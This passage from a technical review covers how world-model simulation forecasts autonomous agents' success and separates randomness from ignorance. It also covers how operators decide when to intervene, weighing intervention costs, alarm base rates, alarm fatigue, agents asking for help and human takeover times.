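With a good enough simulator, an operator could discover before deployment that the CoinRun agent misses the coin. The operator would move the coin in a simulated level, let the agent play, and check whether it collects the coin. The operator decides what counts as success, so this check doesn't depend on what the agent learned to value, unlike the signals a run-time monitor uses.

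The simulator is a world model, and a forecast with it takes five steps:

1. Observe the present state of the agent and its surroundings.
2. Give that state to the policy, which chooses an action.
3. Give the state and the action to the world model, which draws one possible next state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each new simulated state until the task ends or time runs out.
5. Run the whole simulation many times from the same start and count the successes.

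The simulation starts from a real state, but after that the policy reacts to states predicted by the world model, so an early prediction error can change the rest of the simulated run. But the forecast applies to the agent's exact current situation, even if no recorded run began there, whereas a performance map gives only the average result of runs that began in similar situations.

If 83 of 100 simulated runs succeed, the forecast success rate is 83%, with a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 3.8 percentage points, and a 95% Wilson interval from about 74% to 89%. Simulated runs often take little compute, so an engineer can do enough of them to make this error very small. With 8,300 successes in 10,000 runs, the interval extends less than one percentage point either way.

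However, that interval covers only the random variation among simulated runs. If the world model was trained on data from a dry floor and the real floor is wet, the robot's true chance might be 40%. Ten thousand runs would still give a forecast near 83%, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### A world model for a robot arm

In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) built a world model for Pusher, a task in which a simulated arm with two joints has to push a ball to a target. For one starting position, they used 100 simulated runs to produce the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The same runs gave a 4% chance that the ball would exceed 0.8 metres per second, and showed when the arm was likely to first touch the ball.

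The world model is a recurrent variational autoencoder, a relative of the networks that Prashant and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar transitions. Its encoder compresses each step into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the next state from the code, the current state and the action. Training minimises:

loss = rebuilding error + β × *D*(codes ‖ bell curve)

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. To make a forecast, the program skips the encoder, draws a random code from that bell curve and passes it through the decoder. Each code gives a different possible next state. The team raised β gradually from 0 to above 1, because too much weight on the second term early in training can produce a network that doesn't use the codes and predicts the same future every time.

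A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. This helps in a version of Pusher where the arm's strength varies between 50% and 100% and the world model receives no measurement of it. A model with memory can simulate an arm that starts a run weak and stays weak to the end. A model without memory in effect samples a new strength at every step, so the strong and weak steps average out and every run resembles one with an arm of medium strength.

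Acharya and colleagues compared the autoencoder with two simpler networks. One predicts a bell curve for the next state and has no memory. The other has a memory but predicts a single next state, so all its simulated runs are identical and its forecast is always 0% or 100%. In the random versions of the tasks, the team added noise to the agent's actions. The table gives Brier scores over 1,000 forecasts for each task, and lower is better:

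| Task | Recurrent autoencoder | Bell-curve network | Single-prediction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no randomness | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, random | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no randomness | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, random | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

For a network that forecasts only 0% or 100%, the Brier score is the share of wrong forecasts, so the single-prediction network was wrong about 48.5% of the time in the random version of CartPole. The bell-curve network scored 0.313 there, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Bell curves fit Pusher poorly because the arm either strikes the ball or misses it. This produces two clusters of outcomes, and a single bell curve puts much of its probability in the gap between them.

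The agent in these tests was a planner rather than a trained policy network. At each step, it simulated many short sequences of actions in another learned model and carried out the first action of the best sequence. The autoencoder learned from recordings of random actions so that it could work with any agent. The drawback is that random actions rarely resemble the long, purposeful sequences of a competent agent.

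All five rows report forecasts under kinds of randomness that the world model could learn from its recordings. They are good evidence that it can estimate the role of chance in familiar conditions, but they don't show how well it would do so under a distribution shift.

### Separating randomness from ignorance

A forecast of 83% could mean that chance changes the outcome in about one run in six, or that the world model has too little data on the current situation. More data reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but not the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty).

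In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), Acharya, Russell and Ahmed estimated the two separately by training an ensemble of recurrent autoencoders. The entropy of the combined forecast measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the separate forecasts measures randomness. The difference is ignorance:

ignorance = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ)

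Here *p*ₘ is the forecast of network *m*, *M* is the number of networks and *p̄* is the average of their forecasts. Suppose two networks forecast whether the arm will hit the ball. If both give a hit a 50% chance, the entropy of the average forecast and the average entropy of the two forecasts are both 1 bit, so ignorance is zero. If one gives a hit a 100% chance and the other gives it 0%, the average forecast is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is zero, so the full 1 bit of uncertainty is ignorance.

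The team applied this to Pusher with a time limit of 30 seconds. In the last version, the arm and ball started in states outside the range of the training data:

| Version of Pusher | Randomness (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Outside the training data | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

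Ignorance rose outside the training data, as it should have. But the forecast chance of success was still 84.3%, higher than in the random version, where the world model was better supported by its training data. The paper doesn't report the actual success rate, so 84.3% may have been accurate or badly wrong. An operator who received only that number could not have known that it rested on extrapolation.

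The ignorance score doesn't supply an error margin for the forecast either, because it describes the positions and speeds of the arm and ball, averaged over time. Networks can predict different paths for the ball and still all predict that it will reach the target. Reporting each network's own forecast of success would be more useful. Five networks that all forecast 84% give the same average as four that forecast 95% to 99% and one that forecasts 31%, but the one low forecast is a good reason to examine the case more closely.

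The split between randomness and ignorance is also less clean than the formula suggests. A network with little training data makes mistakes, and an autoencoder that has to reproduce the observed outcomes will spread its forecasts widely enough to cover them. The extra spread then counts as randomness, although more data would remove it. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to correct this double counting by splitting each prediction error in two:

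*y* − *ȳ* = (*y* − *ŷ*ₘ) + (*ŷ*ₘ − *ȳ*)

Here *y* is the actual outcome, *ŷ*ₘ is one network's prediction and *ȳ* is the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose the ball stops at 50 centimetres, the average prediction is 48 and one network predicts 44. The total error, *y* − *ȳ*, is 2. It is the sum of *y* − *ŷ*ₘ, which is 6 and which the team attributes to randomness, and *ŷ*ₘ − *ȳ*, which is −4 and measures that network's disagreement with the average. Another autoencoder learns to produce errors like the 6, and the program adds them to the ensemble's predictions.

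But in an environment with no randomness, the 6 would be entirely the network's error. The method may therefore work largely because the additional autoencoder corrects the ensemble.

It worked well on Pusher, with Brier scores of 0.072 with full data and 0.061 with a tenth as much. On a simulated drone with a hidden payload, it scored 0.190 with more data and 0.245 with less, and the latter is barely better than always forecasting 50%. The plain recurrent autoencoder did surprisingly badly on Pusher, scoring 0.391 and 0.439, though a model of that type had scored 0.119 on the random version of the task a year earlier. Changing the set-up of nominally the same task was apparently enough to make its forecasts worse than always forecasting 50%.

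### Confidence in beating a target

Outcome assessment, part of a framework by Israelsen and colleagues, uses simulated runs to express how confident one can be that the agent will beat a target set by the user. In their running example, a self-driving truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher might require the truck to arrive within a certain time, and can call off the delivery before the truck leaves.

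In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) account for how far each simulated run beats or misses the target, rather than simply counting the runs that meet it. For the runs that meet the target, they add one to each margin and sum the results, weighted by probability. They do the same for the runs that miss, then convert the ratio of the two totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

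Suppose the target is 60 seconds, nine of ten simulated runs take 55 seconds, and one takes 200. The good runs contribute 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the bad run contributes 0.1 × 141 = 14.1. If equal totals correspond to a confidence of 0.5, the result is 5.4 / 19.5, or about 0.28, which is "bad confidence" on the team's scale. The measure is sensible if very late arrivals have serious consequences, but an operator who read 0.28 as the probability of meeting the target would be seriously misled, because nine of the ten runs met it.

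*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that telling operators a robot's assessment of its own proficiency before a task reduced task failures. The paper also cautions that an assessment can quickly become outdated as conditions change.

### Simulating again after a surprise

An obvious remedy is to repeat the simulation at every step, but that may take too much computing. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, repeat it only when events depart from the earlier simulation. They measure the departure with the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one that occurred:

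*SI*(*e*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, over all *x* for which *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

Here, *e* is the observed event and *p* is the predicted distribution. An index near 1 means the event was among the most likely, and an index near 0 means almost every other outcome was more likely. Suppose the simulation predicts a 70% chance that the agent will see no craters, a 20% chance of one, a 7% chance of two and a 3% chance of three. If the agent sees one, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.03.

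The program stores the distributions predicted by the first simulation. At each step it calculates the index for every quantity it tracks, and if the lowest falls below 0.05, it simulates the rest of the task again from the agent's actual state. In the crater example, two or more craters would trigger a new simulation, which would happen at one check in ten even if the prediction were exactly right. An unnecessary simulation uses computing time but doesn't interrupt the agent, so it does less harm than a monitor's false alarm.

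In the test, the agent made deliveries on a 50-by-50 grid and could choose any of three goals. Craters damaged it, and dust zones made its movements erratic. It had trained without obstacles and had no skill at avoiding them, so its only protection was to choose a goal with a safer route. In one condition it chose at random, in a second it chose the goal with the highest simulated confidence at the start, and in a third it could choose again after each surprise.

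The agent attempted 100 deliveries in every condition. With fixed obstacles, simulating once at the start worked as well as simulating repeatedly, and both beat choosing at random. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the agent's knowledge, simulating repeatedly led to significantly more deliveries than simulating once or choosing at random. In a further test, confidence fell after obstacles appeared and rose after they vanished.

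This is a mild form of distribution shift. The simulator used the true rules of the environment, including how the dust scattered the agent, and lacked only the positions of the new obstacles. The agent's sensor could count these obstacles from up to ten squares away. If the team had added ice, which the simulator did not model, a surprise would have triggered a new simulation with the same wrong rules.

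The 2024 study moved to a wheeled robot in Webots, a detailed physics simulator, and also set up tests with a real robot, using sandbags and a cardboard box as obstacles. In simulation, the lowest surprise index across the robot's coordinates averaged 0.88 over a run when the world model included a patch of rough ground. It averaged 0.16 when the model omitted the patch, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path. The check took 0.003 seconds, but each new simulation took about 46 seconds, for a drive meant to last at most 60. The team didn't count simulation time as driving time, but a real rescue robot would have to stop during each simulation or keep driving with an outdated forecast.

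Conlon and colleagues tried seven trigger levels and found that more sensitive triggers gave more accurate forecasts but required more computation. They measured accuracy against the forecast the same simulator gave when it ran at every step. The result therefore shows that the trigger seldom misses a change the simulator can represent, but it does not show how often the robot actually arrived in time.

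### Robots in generated video

Simulating a robot that works from cameras requires a world model that predicts images. Since 2025, several groups have adapted video generators for this purpose. The policy receives a generated image, chooses its movements, and receives the next image, as in the five steps above. Most of these policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the forecasting method is the same.

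*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) checked a world model's forecasts against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in familiar conditions. The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to the scene, and built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and toys the least. Forecast and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across four kinds of change, which are too few to make that figure precise.

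The simulations also exposed specific failures. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a banana. When told to close a laptop, it closed the laptop with scissors lying on it, and the team saw the same unsafe behaviour when it recreated the scene with real objects. However, the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and the predicted success rates were consistently too low.

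Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of real runs and the forecasts are 45%, 30% and 15%, the correlation is perfect, but each forecast is half the real rate. The forecasts would help a developer choose a policy but mislead an operator deciding whether to use it. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's sequence of actions instead of letting the policy react to the generated images. This removes much of the difficulty of forecasting, because the actions already reflect what the policy did.

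Whether a generated video shows a success also has to be judged, often by another AI model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that errors from both the world model and the judge then affect the forecast.

### Wrong in the same places

The central difficulty is that a learned world model is also trained on past conditions. It often lacks data on the same situations the agent does, so its forecasts are least reliable when an operator needs them most. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that forecasts were too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality.

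Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which may explain the optimism. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this optimism directly. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, and counted how often the generated video showed a failure. For the six models that take a robot's exact movements as input, the share ranged from 13% to 49%. Further training, mostly on successes, improved one model's videos of ordinary tasks, raising its completion score from 14% to 92%, but its share of correctly shown failures fell from 49% to 23%.

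Training on successes may not always have this effect. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) gives examples of a world model generating realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object, after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. Because the examples were selected, they don't establish how often the model generates a failure when one would really occur.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models can locate the point at which a policy starts to fail. Using a conventional robot simulator as the reference, the researchers found 60 pairs of scenes in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size lowered the policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran the same policies in seven learned world models. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in only 69% of pairs for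 position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Repeating the runs in the reference simulator identified it in 95% to 100% of pairs.

The world model understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. One policy picked up a bottle every time when it lay at −60 degrees and never when it was turned to −80. Four models predicted that this turn would help, one predicted no effect, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 points, when the actual drop was 100.

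These pairs are a severe test because the team chose them for their large drops. A model that placed the same drop at −90 degrees would also score badly on them, although its forecasts would be right almost everywhere else. The mistake would still matter to an operator, because the bottle at −80 degrees would look safe. The models were also poor at predicting where in a task a policy fails. In a block-sorting task, 66% of one policy's reference runs failed at grasping the smallest block, but one world model predicted that only 6% would fail there and 46% would fail at placing a block, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to fix the wrong skill.

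### Correcting the simulator

Surprise triggers detect a wrong forecast only after the agent has met the new condition, and they don't supply the right forecast. If damage halved the turning rate of Allen's pursuer, a new simulation would start from the pursuer's true position but still assume full turning ability, so the next few turns would set off the trigger again. Repeated triggers soon after a new simulation therefore suggest that the world model is wrong, and the operator should stop relying on its forecasts.

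Ensembles can give an earlier warning, because their predictions about a simulated future can disagree before the agent gets there. High disagreement is a good reason to doubt a forecast. But disagreement revealed changed conditions poorly in Haider and colleagues' tests, so its absence is weak evidence that a forecast is reliable.

Another approach is to train the world model to depict failures accurately. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object. Additional training reduced the average error in forecast success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Like *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, it used action sequences supplied by the policies.

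Physics-based simulators such as Webots do not depend on recordings, because people write their rules. The rules for gravity and friction still apply in a scene that no robot has visited. But someone has to build the scene and enter the right values, and the simulation will not account for a worn tyre unless someone adds it. The Gemini Robotics Team notes that soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate, and that matching a simulator's images to real ones can take months.

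When the right value for a simulation setting is unknown, an engineer can simulate several. Suppose the pursuer catches its target in 90% of simulated runs with full turning ability, 85% with three-quarters and 20% with half. The operator then knows that a small loss of turning ability hardly matters and a large one will probably let the target escape, and can check the steering before relying on the forecast. This works only for faults that someone thought to simulate, and each extra value adds computing time.

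Researchers still use most learned simulators to compare policies before deployment. Agia describes, as future work, world models that would let robots anticipate failures during operation. Such a system would need testing in conditions missing from its training data, as Xu and colleagues did with DreamTest. DreamTest's simulated forecasts were accurate in only one of the two parking tests with such conditions.

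## When and how operators should intervene

A forecast prevents a failure only if someone acts on it. Suppose a simulation gives Allen's pursuer a 40% chance of losing its target. The operator could call off the chase to save fuel, let the pursuer carry on, or wait a few seconds for a better forecast. The best choice depends on the downsides of each option and how likely it is to help.

### What an operator can do

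An operator, or a program acting for one, has seven main responses to choose from:

| Response | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | An operator sends the pursuer after a slower target instead | A forecast before the run starts |
| Slow down | A car drives more slowly in fog | A task in which going slower lowers the risk |
| Gather more data | A robot looks at an object from another angle | Time, and a sensor that can settle the doubt |
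| Switch to a safe controller | A drone changes to a simple program that only hovers | A second controller that works in the present conditions |
| Ask for help | A robot asks which of two boxes to lift | Someone who knows the answer and can reply in time |
| Hand over control | A driver takes the wheel | A person who is ready and knows what is happening |
| Stop | A robot arm freezes | A position in which stopping is safe |

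To decline a task, a robot has to estimate its chances of success before it starts. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a small humanoid robot a stored probability of success for each action it knows. For a new task, the program multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so a task with seven steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has about a 70% chance. If the robot has never tried a basic action, the program assumes 50%. Multiplying works only if the steps fail independently. On a slippery floor, all seven steps might become harder at once, while the stored probabilities would still come from dry floors.

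Switching controllers has a similar weakness. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) describes a simulated robot with two specialist controllers, trained with torsos three and five times the normal weight. The paper also reports tests on four changes that neither specialist had trained on. When the change was lower friction or heavier damping, the ordinary controller still scored over 900, and the system left it in charge about 99% of the time. When the torso was twice as heavy or the gearing was weaker, the ordinary controller scored only 40 and 63. The system detected the trouble and brought in the specialists in more than half of these cases, but the scores did not improve because neither specialist could handle the changes.

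### When stepping in is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows when an intervention pays. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails if nobody acts, *L* the loss from a failure, *C* the cost of intervening, and *e* the chance that the intervention prevents a failure that would otherwise happen. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Intervening costs *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the operator pays for the intervention and some failures still happen. Intervening is cheaper when *C* is less than *peL*, which gives the rule:

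intervene if *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a failed delivery costs $1,000, and handing control to a person costs $50 and prevents half of the failures. A handover then saves money on average if the predicted chance of failure is above 50 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 10%. Waiting usually makes the forecast more accurate, but it leaves less time to act. If a later handover prevents only one failure in ten, the threshold rises to 50%. If it prevents fewer than one in twenty, it costs more than it saves even when failure is certain.

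The same arithmetic helps in choosing between responses. The table adds two more options to the delivery example and gives the average cost of each at four levels of risk:

| Response | Cost | Failures prevented | 5% risk | 10% risk | 40% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | None | $50 | $100 | $400 | $900 |
| Slow down | $20 | 30% | $55 | $90 | $300 | $650 |
| Hand over control | $50 | 50% | $75 | $100 | $250 | $500 |
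| Stop and abandon the delivery | $300 | All | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

With these numbers, the operator should do nothing below a risk of about 7%, slow the robot down between 7% and 15%, take over between 15% and 50%, and stop it above 50%. A single alarm threshold could distinguish between only two of these four responses.

The rule needs a real probability, not a score like DreamTest's that only ranks runs by risk. The other quantities can also be hard to estimate. Few operators know how many failures their interventions prevent, because they rarely find out what would have happened otherwise.

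The same choice arises in Allen's aircraft search, where the analyst checks 100 unfamiliar images and 10 doubtful ones and leaves 890 to the program. Suppose a check costs $1, a mistake costs $20, and the analyst catches nine mistakes in ten. Checking an image saves money on average if the risk of a mistake is above 1 / (0.9 × 20), or about 6%. The analyst can compare this figure with the forecasts for the 10 doubtful images, but has no reliable forecast for the 100 unfamiliar ones and so has to assume that their risk is high or check a sample to estimate it.

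Allen suggests that the analyst could also spot-check some of the 890 images and look at the conditions and strategy behind each answer, such as "airport" and "looked for wings". Spot checks are the only way in this example to learn how many mistakes MindfuL misses, but the analyst would need to do many of them. If 60 random checks find no mistakes, the analyst can rule out only error rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence, so the 890 images could still contain more than 40 mistakes.

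Sorting images is also easier than supervising a robot, because an image can wait until the analyst is free.

### How often an alarm is right

An alarm doesn't tell the operator how likely a failure is. That also depends on the base rate, *r*, which is the share of all runs that fail. Take an imaginary monitor that catches 91% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of good runs. After an alarm, the probability of failure is:

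P(failure | alarm) = 0.91*r* / (0.91*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*))

The top of the fraction is the share of runs with a correct alarm, and the bottom is the share with any alarm. For 1,000 runs, the results are:

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Failures among runs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 46 | 95 | 32% | 0.5% |
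| 30% | 273 | 70 | 80% | 4% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but the share of its alarms that are correct rises from about one in three when 5% of runs fail to about four in five when 30% fail. Many real monitors would do worse. For example, FIPER's best setting also caught 91% of failures, but it flagged 35% of successful runs, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct at a 5% failure rate.

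Operators can be right to act on an alarm even when most alarms are false. In the delivery example, taking over is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 10%. If 5% of runs fail, the risk after an alarm is 32%, so the operator should take over after every alarm, although about two in three takeovers will be unnecessary. If only 1% of runs fail, the risk after an alarm is 8%, and slowing down is the better response.

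A distribution shift changes these figures, but the alarm sounds the same. An operator who has learned on ordinary days that most alarms are false may dismiss one on a day when nearly a third of runs are failing. The monitor itself may also get worse. If its false-alarm rate rises to 60% in the new conditions, then at a failure rate of 30%, only 39% of alarms will be right instead of 80%. Operators therefore need to know roughly how often the agent fails in the present conditions. A performance map can provide this estimate if it covers those conditions.

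### Ignored alarms and misplaced trust

People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding. Network security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and report that 83% are false, according to figures from the company Vectra AI cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026). A team that picked alerts at random would miss about 500 real ones a day. The same paper cites hospital studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. An intensive-care bed can produce 350 alarms a day, and nurses then respond measurably more slowly to real emergencies.

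False alarms take time to check and also make operators respond less effectively to later alarms. Suppose operators tired of false alarms in the delivery example prevent only a quarter of failures instead of half. The threshold for taking over then rises from a 10% risk to 20%, so alarms for risks between those levels are no longer worth answering. One remedy is to interrupt a person only when the risk is high and let the agent slow down by itself when the risk is moderate.

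Reliable automation causes the opposite problem. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) distinguishes complacency, a general expectation that the technology will work, from automation bias, which is relying on it without checking what it does. Even experts are prone to this. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites a 2012 review that found clinicians deferred to automated advice even when it was wrong.

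*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* adds that complacency grows when people are busy and when the automation's reliability stays constant. An operator of a very good agent is in this position. If 1% of runs fail, the hypothetical monitor misses about one failure in every 1,000 runs. The operator will probably miss it too, because nobody can watch that many runs with full attention.

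### Robots that report their confidence

An operator could receive a statement of the robot's confidence instead of an alarm. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* tested whether such statements help, in an online experiment with 155 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid, and could drive it by hand, let it drive itself or abort the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris made a self-driving robot stray into a neighbouring square. The map showed only the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored.

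In some tasks, participants saw a sentence above the map that rated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". One group received informed reports, based on 100 simulated runs of the task, and another received reports that the program picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without a report. The researchers also varied how well the robots drove, so some followed a good route and others made half their moves at random.

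Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Aborting always prevents a failure, so by the rule above it is worthwhile when the risk of failure is over 3/5, or 60%. Driving ten squares by hand loses 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of failure by more than 20 percentage points. Participants therefore had good reason to want an accurate forecast.

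Informed reports led to significantly fewer failures than no reports, an effect the researchers rate as moderate. Participants also aborted more often, so some of the failures they avoided may have become abandoned tasks. An abort still scored better than a failure, leaving 2 points instead of none. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent even though each participant did several, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

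The reports hardly changed how much people trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither rise was statistically significant. Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a similar online study in which the robot's statements increased trust, improved performance and helped people choose when to let the robot drive. More trust is useful only if it is warranted, so how people divided the driving is a better measure than trust.

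Participants drove more themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence and let it drive more when it reported good confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate, so an inaccurate one could lead someone to let a failing robot continue. The main comparison left out the random reports, so it doesn't establish how much of the drop in failures depended on the reports being accurate.

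Both experiments used reports made before the task began. Conlon and colleagues later built the system that simulates the task again after a surprise, which also sends the supervisor a new report. If the new report shows that the task has become easier, the supervisor can give the robot more freedom. The team demonstrated this on a small scale with a human supervisor. A controlled experiment would have to test whether repeated reports help people or whether people start to ignore them.

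### Agents that learn when to ask for help

If an agent could detect when it needed help, its operator would not have to watch it all the time. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested how well current methods do this. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for yield and request control), pairs a novice agent, trained on the ordinary version of a task, with an expert trained or programmed for a changed version. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts. This is difficult because the policy has to be ready before the novice has encountered either the expert or the changed conditions.

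Asking for help has a price. For each step under the expert's control, the benchmark deducts:

α × (expert's average total reward / average number of steps)

The user sets α between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If α is 0.4, each step of help deducts 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points, so handing over the whole run leaves 10 − 4 = 6 points. A novice that earns 5 points alone should then hand over the whole run rather than work alone. If α is 0.6, handing over the whole run leaves only 4 points, and the novice should work alone. The best policy would usually do better than either option by asking for help only at the steps where it makes a difference.

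Researchers compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should ask for help, in 19 environments that included grid mazes, robot-arm tasks and video games such as CoinRun. Some methods asked when the agent's confidence fell below a threshold, and others when a detector flagged the input as unfamiliar. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence thresholds beat the unfamiliarity detector in 10.

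To find out how much better the timing could be, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a near-optimal coordination policy with full access to the expert and the changed conditions. Real users would not have this access, so the policy is only a benchmark. Current methods often performed far worse, especially in the video games and robot-arm tasks. Replacing the simple threshold rules with policies trained this way substantially improved the score in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing a better threshold made little difference except in CoinRun and one other game. The main weakness therefore seems to be relying on a single score and a cut-off to decide when to ask the expert.

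The yardstick policies also did better in 15 environments with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal signals. Training an agent to do a task alone apparently doesn't give it internal signals that show clearly when it needs help.

The methods had some advantages they would lack in practice. To choose thresholds, the team trained a weak agent, used the original novice as its expert, and measured how well they worked together on the training tasks. This worked well, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do in the new conditions. The team also excluded environments where the weak agent couldn't imitate the novice's performance in those conditions well enough. The experts were programs that could take control for a single step and give it back. A person couldn't do that, so asking for help at random would probably work much worse with a human helper.

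Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability by consulting a mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward where some mistakes are permanent. They proved that the number of questions can grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in a million (0.1%).

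The proof assumes the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. This condition is hard for agents in this field to meet because, as the Amidar agents showed, two states that look alike to a person may not be alike for the agent.

A rescue can also provide training data. Zhang and colleagues let EqC's alarm decide when an expert should take over a real two-armed robot, then trained the robot on recordings of the rescues. For comparison, a skilled operator watched a robot with the same policy and decided when to step in. With the same amount of rescue data, the results were:

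| Task | Success before | After alarm-triggered rescues | After operator-triggered rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0% | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| Folding clothes | 30% | 98.3% | 55.0% |

The moments the alarm flagged were apparently more instructive than those the operator chose. The comparison measures what the robot learned afterwards, not how many failures each type of intervention prevented at the time.

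The team also replaced the human rescuer with an AI agent that used the model GPT-6 Astra. After practising on the robot, the agent finished folding the clothes each time the alarm sounded. Training the robot on six of these rescues raised its success rate from 30% to 100% (20 out of 20 trials), a result compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The agent had practised this task, including takeovers from half-folded clothes, so the experiment didn't test how it would cope with an emergency it had never seen.

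### How long people take to respond

Most evidence on human takeovers comes from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over in situations they can't handle. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds.

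Some drivers also take far longer than average to respond, so a warning that allows only the average time would be too short for many drivers. Traffic affects response times too. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car makers show a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably watching the road closely. An operator supervising several robots from another room may need much longer than either group.

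Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as drivers get more time, but worsen if the warning comes unnecessarily early. Drivers overreact when they have too little time, and may lose alertness or mistake the warning for a false alarm when they have too much. The team recommends predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. A car might give 5 seconds to a driver watching a quiet road and 12 to one who is reading.

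*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that a driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity both help predict how well a takeover goes, and each provides information the other does not. A system that adapts its warnings would need to estimate both.

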